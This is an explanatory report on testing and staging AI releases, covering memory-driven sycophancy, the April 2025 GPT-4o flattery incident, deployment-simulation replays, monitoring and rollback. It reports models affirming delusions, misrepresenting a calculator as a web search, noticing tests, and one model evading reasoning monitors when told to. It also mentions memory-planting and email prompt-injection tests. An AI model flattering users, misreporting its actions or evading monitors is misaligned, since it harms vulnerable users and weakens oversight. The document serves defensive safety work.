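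*Recalling Too Well* (2026) is stronger evidence because it measured whether stored conversations changed a model's answers. When the stored conversation contained correct information, models that were initially wrong switched to the right answer on 72–87% of moral questions and 38–43% of science questions. Stored conversations also led models to adopt users' mistakes. With one memory system, sycophancy on moral questions fell from 24.8% to 15.7% if the assistant had disagreed with the user in the earlier conversation. Memory's effect on sycophancy therefore depends partly on what the assistant said when the memory was formed, so a model that fails to correct a user once may repeat the mistake later.

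The evidence on delusions is less direct. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) introduced 16 simulated conversations of 12 turns each, and scored whether models confirmed delusions, enabled harm or offered help. Conversations this short cannot show a gradual decline over weeks. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) followed 15 models through 30 simulated days with a user whose psychosis was developing, and found four patterns of behaviour, each causing harm in its own way. This is good evidence that models differ over time, but to find out how much memory contributes, testers would need to run the same 30 days with memory on and off.

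### A test plan

Suppose Model M's developer wants to extend the context window from 32,000 to 500,000 tokens and add memory. It could vary four things:

| What to vary | Values | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| **Length** | 1,000, 8,000, 32,000, 128,000 and 500,000 tokens | The requests, some harmful and some harmless |
| **Position** | The request at the start, middle or end of the text | The text and its length |
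| **Turns** | Replies 1, 10, 50 and 200 in a conversation | The simulated user's aim and persistence |
| **Sessions** | 1, 5 and 30, with memory on and off | The script for each session |

The added text should include ordinary documents and past conversations, since few users upload random words. Some requests should be explicitly harmful, and others should be recognizable as harmful only when M combines several passages.

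The developer should then plot the share of safe responses against each variable, with a second line for the success rate on harmless tasks. If M responds safely 96% of the time at 32,000 tokens, 95% at 128,000 and 84% at 500,000, the average of about 92% would hide the drop. The developer could launch the 128,000-token window and keep working on the longer one. If success on harmless tasks also falls at 500,000 tokens, M may be losing track of the text, which more refusal training would not fix.

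Small samples can hide a real decline. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 95% to 90%, the developer needs about 430 independent trials at each of the two points. Testing every combination of five lengths, three positions and three numbers of sessions would mean 45 combinations and more than 19,000 trials. Varying one factor at a time, then combining the values that gave the worst results, would need fewer trials.

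To test memory, testers should put a warning sign in one session and an ambiguous request in a much later one. They should also use a document to plant a false note in M's memory, then check whether M tells the user about it and whether it affects later answers. Once the user deletes the note, testers should check later answers again to confirm that the deletion worked.

Simulated users may behave differently from real ones. *DelusionEval* (2026) makes this criticism of earlier tests for delusions, none of which used data from real conversations. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI took real conversations, removed identifying details and had the new model write the final reply. Model M's developer could do the same with its longest conversations. This would test M on realistic histories, but it could not show how the user would have responded to M's reply, so the developer would still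 need simulated users to continue the conversation.

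## Releasing in stages, monitoring and rolling back

Tests with simulated users and attacks can miss problems that appear only in real use. A developer can limit the harm from these problems by releasing a new feature to a few people first, expanding access in steps, and keeping the ability to withdraw it.

| Step | Evidence it provides | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Limited preview** | How real people use the feature, and its common faults | Rare harms, slow harms and most attackers |
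| **Gradual expansion** | Rarer faults, and use by a wider range of people | Attacks that become worthwhile only when everyone has the feature |
| **Stopping conditions** | Whether a known problem exceeds a limit set before the results came in | Problems nobody thought to measure |
| **Monitoring** | How often harm occurs in full use, and how attackers adapt | Harm that happens outside the product or looks like ordinary use |
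| **Rollback** | Whether the problem disappears along with the change | Lasting effects of the time the feature was available |
| **Revised safety case** | Which launch assumptions real use has supported or contradicted | Assumptions nobody wrote down |

### What a preview can rule out

Suppose Model M's developer gives a new email feature to a preview group and finds no harmful events in 10,000 sessions. If each session independently has a probability *p* of causing harm, the chance of seeing none in *n* sessions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a *p* of about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. At 95% confidence, the true rate could be as high as about 0.03%. At that rate, 100 million sessions after a full release would produce about 30,000 harmful events.

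This calculation assumes the developer notices every harmful event. If its monitoring catches only half of them, the upper limit doubles to 0.06%. The sessions may also not be independent. If 200 people account for all 10,000 sessions, and the harm depends on how someone's mailbox is set up, the preview can rule out only problems that affect more than about 1.5% of users.

Looking for unknown kinds of fault takes more data than looking for known ones. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) assumed that an automated audit would reliably find a new kind of misbehaviour only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. With about 700,000 samples, they could rule out only kinds that occurred in more than about 0.003% of responses. That limit is nearly seven times the one given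 by the rule of three.

### Why preview users are different

People who join a preview usually know the feature is experimental, and many are enthusiasts who watch it closely. Later users include people who approve requests without reading them, people in distress, and employees whose company switched the feature on. A developer can reduce this difference by inviting a random sample of users instead of taking volunteers, but people can still decline. Previews also tend to have extra limits. For example, Anthropic's first browser pilot blocked financial sites, so it could provide little evidence about banking.

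Attackers differ most between a preview and a full release, because a criminal who hides instructions in emails has little to gain when 1,000 people have the feature and much more when a million do. A preview without a successful attack is therefore very weak evidence of resistance to prompt injection, and the developer still needs to hire people to attack the product. Slow harms are also easy to miss, since a two-week preview cannot show what happens to someone who relies on M for six months.

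### Expanding access and deciding when to stop

The next table assumes that M's developer expands access in steps and finds no harmful events. It gives the worst case consistent with the evidence at each stage.

| Completed stage | Sessions | Highest likely rate of harm | Harmful events at that rate in the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff only | 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 in 10,000 sessions |
| Preview | 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 in 1 million sessions |
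| 1% of users | 1 million | 0.0003% | 300 in 100 million sessions |

Adding the stage with 1% of users reduces the worst case at full release from 30,000 harmful events to 300. That stage could cause up to 300 harmful events, but a developer monitoring it would probably stop after the first few. Staged release works only if each stage lasts long enough for harm to occur and for someone to report it.

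OpenAI also stages releases within the company. It restricted the use of Astra models at first, then made them broadly available to staff as coding agents.

Before a preview starts, the developer should decide what results would end it, because a bad result is easy to explain away when the launch date is close. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) recommended setting thresholds in advance and naming who can act on them. They favoured automatic action when harm would spread faster than people could respond, and human judgement for problems that no threshold anticipated. In one of their hypothetical cases, the service closes to all but essential customers once users mark more than 3% of answers as unsatisfactory. The night team can then order a full shutdown without first contacting the chief executive.

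Suppose M's developer would tolerate one minor mistake, such as an email to the wrong colleague, in every 10,000 sessions. It could stop a 10,000-session preview at the fourth mistake. At the tolerable rate, the preview would reach four mistakes only about 2% of the time. At five times that rate, the rule would stop the preview only about 73% of the time. For a serious harm, such as a leaked mailbox, a single event should be enough to stop the preview.

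### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI tested its April 2025 update to GPT-4o with experts and a small group of users, then released it despite a warning from some of the experts. The update changed the model's behaviour but added no features, so a rule requiring re-evaluation only for new tools or input types would not have covered it.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

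The automated tests of ability and behaviour generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems. In an A/B test, which compares the reactions of users given the new version with those of other users, people seemed to like the update.

Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not specifically report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the favourable numbers. It launched the update because the users who tried it had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

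The A/B test was weaker evidence than it appeared. OpenAI says such tests use measures including thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had just trained the model partly to earn better ratings. A model that had learned to flatter people could therefore do well in the test because it flattered them.

OpenAI began the rollout on 24 April and finished it the next day. According to VentureBeat (2025), users reported that ChatGPT praised almost any idea and even supported delusions and destructive plans. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, citing Bloomberg, describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and to whom ChatGPT gave affirmations celebrating hunger.

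By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the written instructions the model receives before every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults. The Decoder (2025) reported that free users got the old version back first and paying users got it later on Tuesday.

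ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Limiting the update to 1% of them for a week would still have drawn reactions from up to five million people. But a slower rollout would have helped only if OpenAI had looked beyond ratings, for instance by reading a sample of conversations. With fewer users affected, there might also have been fewer public complaints to alert the company.

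OpenAI said it would formally treat deception, unreliability, personality problems and similar issues as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B results were good. It added tests for sycophancy and planned an optional "alpha" stage for some updates. It promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, to announce even subtle updates and to explain their known limitations. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected users to notice little difference.

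### Replaying past conversations

A developer can get some of the evidence a preview would provide without exposing anyone to the new model. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes Deployment Simulation, in which OpenAI takes conversations people had with an earlier model, removes identifying details and the model's last reply, and has the new model write a replacement. Other AI models then grade the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour and search them for new kinds. If OpenAI had done this in April 2025 with a grader for sycophancy, it could have compared the two versions of GPT-4o on ordinary conversations.

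OpenAI tried the method on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering several GPT-5 models. It predicted the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, then compared its predictions with the rates after release. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical prediction would be about 7 or 15 in 100,000.

The replays were also realistic enough that GPT-5.2 classified only 5.1% of them as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and almost all of the traditional tests.

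Williams and colleagues describe the accuracy more cautiously. When the rate of a type of forbidden content changed by at least half, the replays correctly predicted whether it rose or fell in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, the replays were no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The researchers had revised their GPT-5.4 predictions after the model's release, but before they saw the results.

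The least accurate prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator but presents this as a web search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software, which engineers may be able to fix.

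Agentic coding is harder to replay, because the new model may run a command that the old one never tried, and letting it act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI used another model to imitate the tools' responses. It tested this by taking 120,000 coding sessions that its staff had run with GPT-5.4 and replaying them with GPT-5.5. A judge mistook the replay for the real session 49.5% of the time when the imitating model had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past responses and read-only connections, and 11.6% of the time when it had none of these.

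Before releasing Astra, OpenAI used the method again on 54,218 coding tasks. Astra's replays received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of the replays. The rate in the original sessions, which came from several models, was 0.76%. The gap in serious flags was similar when tasks where either model showed such signs were excluded. OpenAI regards the result mainly as evidence about use within the company, because customers' work is different.

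The method is much less useful for a feature with no past usage. If M has never had a mailbox, its old conversations contain no strangers' emails and no requests to send a message. OpenAI warns that past conversations may not match what people do after a new tool appears, and Williams and colleagues say their results do not show that the method can handle a sudden change in affordances. In a companion study, OpenAI replayed WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, and found that predictions were worst where current use differed most from the old conversations, especially in technical and agentic work.

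M's developer could save its preview sessions, with users' permission, and replay them whenever it revises the email feature. The replays would catch some new faults before the next expansion, but they would leave out any group missing from the preview. OpenAI's replays cover only one reply at a time, and cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Behaviour at that rate would still occur 500 times in 100 million messages.

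### Monitoring after release

Once everyone has the feature, the developer can measure rare harms directly and see what real attackers do, but it is harder to tell whether the feature caused a change. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next, although updates to the system prompt may explain some of this. If harmful replies rise by half after M gains email, the cause could be the feature, a news event or the start of the school year. To find out, M's developer could withhold the feature from a random 5% of users for a month and compare the two groups.

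Monitoring can become less effective when the model changes. OpenAI monitors Astra whenever it uses tools for customers, partly by reading its reasoning. But Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write incriminating information in its reasoning, and it could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to. A developer that replaces the model behind a feature should retest the monitor too.

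Some harm never appears in the developer's records. If M emails a confidential contract to the wrong company, the session may look normal, and the recipient may have no account through which to report it. The developer therefore needs a way for people who don't use M to report harm.

### Withdrawing a feature

O'Brien and colleagues listed many options short of a shutdown. For M's email feature, the developer could block particular users, limit the number of emails per hour, let M read messages but not send them, or forbid its use in hospitals. A narrow restriction disrupts fewer people but may leave much of the harm in place, as when X first limited Grok's image editing to paying users.

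Withdrawing a feature becomes harder as more customers depend on it. O'Brien and colleagues noted that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before other businesses had built much on them. They feared that companies would hesitate once a shutdown could break customers' products or send those customers to a competitor. They recommended contracts that explicitly allow withdrawal. For customers whose work affects people's safety, they also recommended agreeing on fallbacks, such as an older model or human staff.

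Anthropic had to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, three days after releasing them. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the US Commerce Department had used export controls to bar foreigners from both models. The government was concerned about a way of getting past Fable 5's safeguards. The order arrived at 5:21pm Eastern time on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Willison (2026), who was checking his access every minute or so, lost it at 9:59pm, when an error message directed him to the older Opus 4.8.

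Anthropic cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A developer can apply a narrow restriction in an emergency only if it has already built the means to do so. Anthropic also objected that a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people.

Anthropic restored the models in stages. Mythos 5 returned to a group of US organisations after the government approved this on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the result as a fragile truce. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also flagged more harmless coding requests. While the models were offline, customers could fall back on those they had been using a week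 earlier, but a company that had relied on a feature for a year might have no alternative ready.

Switching a feature off also leaves some of its effects in place. M's developer cannot recall emails M has sent. The developer would still need to cancel scheduled tasks, revoke M's access to mailboxes, and check whether M's memory still contains instructions that an attacker planted.

Staged release, monitoring and rollback don't work for weights that people have already downloaded. O'Brien and colleagues excluded models with downloadable weights from their framework because the restrictions would be largely unenforceable. The developer can publish a corrected version, but cannot delete existing copies or make anyone update. It could first offer the model only through its own service and publish the weights later, but the evidence from that period would cover the model with the developer's filters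 and monitoring, which anyone who downloads the weights can leave out.

### Revising the safety case and restoring access

After each stage, M's developer should add to the safety case how many sessions took place, who took part, what share of harmful events the monitoring would catch, and the resulting upper limit on harm. If the launch argument assumed that users read every email before approving it, the developer can replace that assumption with a measurement from the preview. A serious incident may require revising the safety case immediately, and may also trigger a legal deadline for reporting it.

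OpenAI keeps a public change log for Astra's system card. On 22 September 2026, for example, it corrected Astra's scores on a health test after finding that it had set up the test wrongly, and added an appendix on two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The log shows outsiders which evidence has changed, but not whether OpenAI reconsidered its decision to release Astra after each correction.

O'Brien and colleagues wanted developers to test a withdrawn model extensively, ideally with outsiders, and review why the original assessment had missed the problem before restoring the model. OpenAI did some of this with its suspended long-running model, recreating earlier failures before it restored limited access. If M's developer repairs the email feature, it should begin again with a small preview. The earlier sessions without harm no longer count towards the 10,000 because they used a different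 version.
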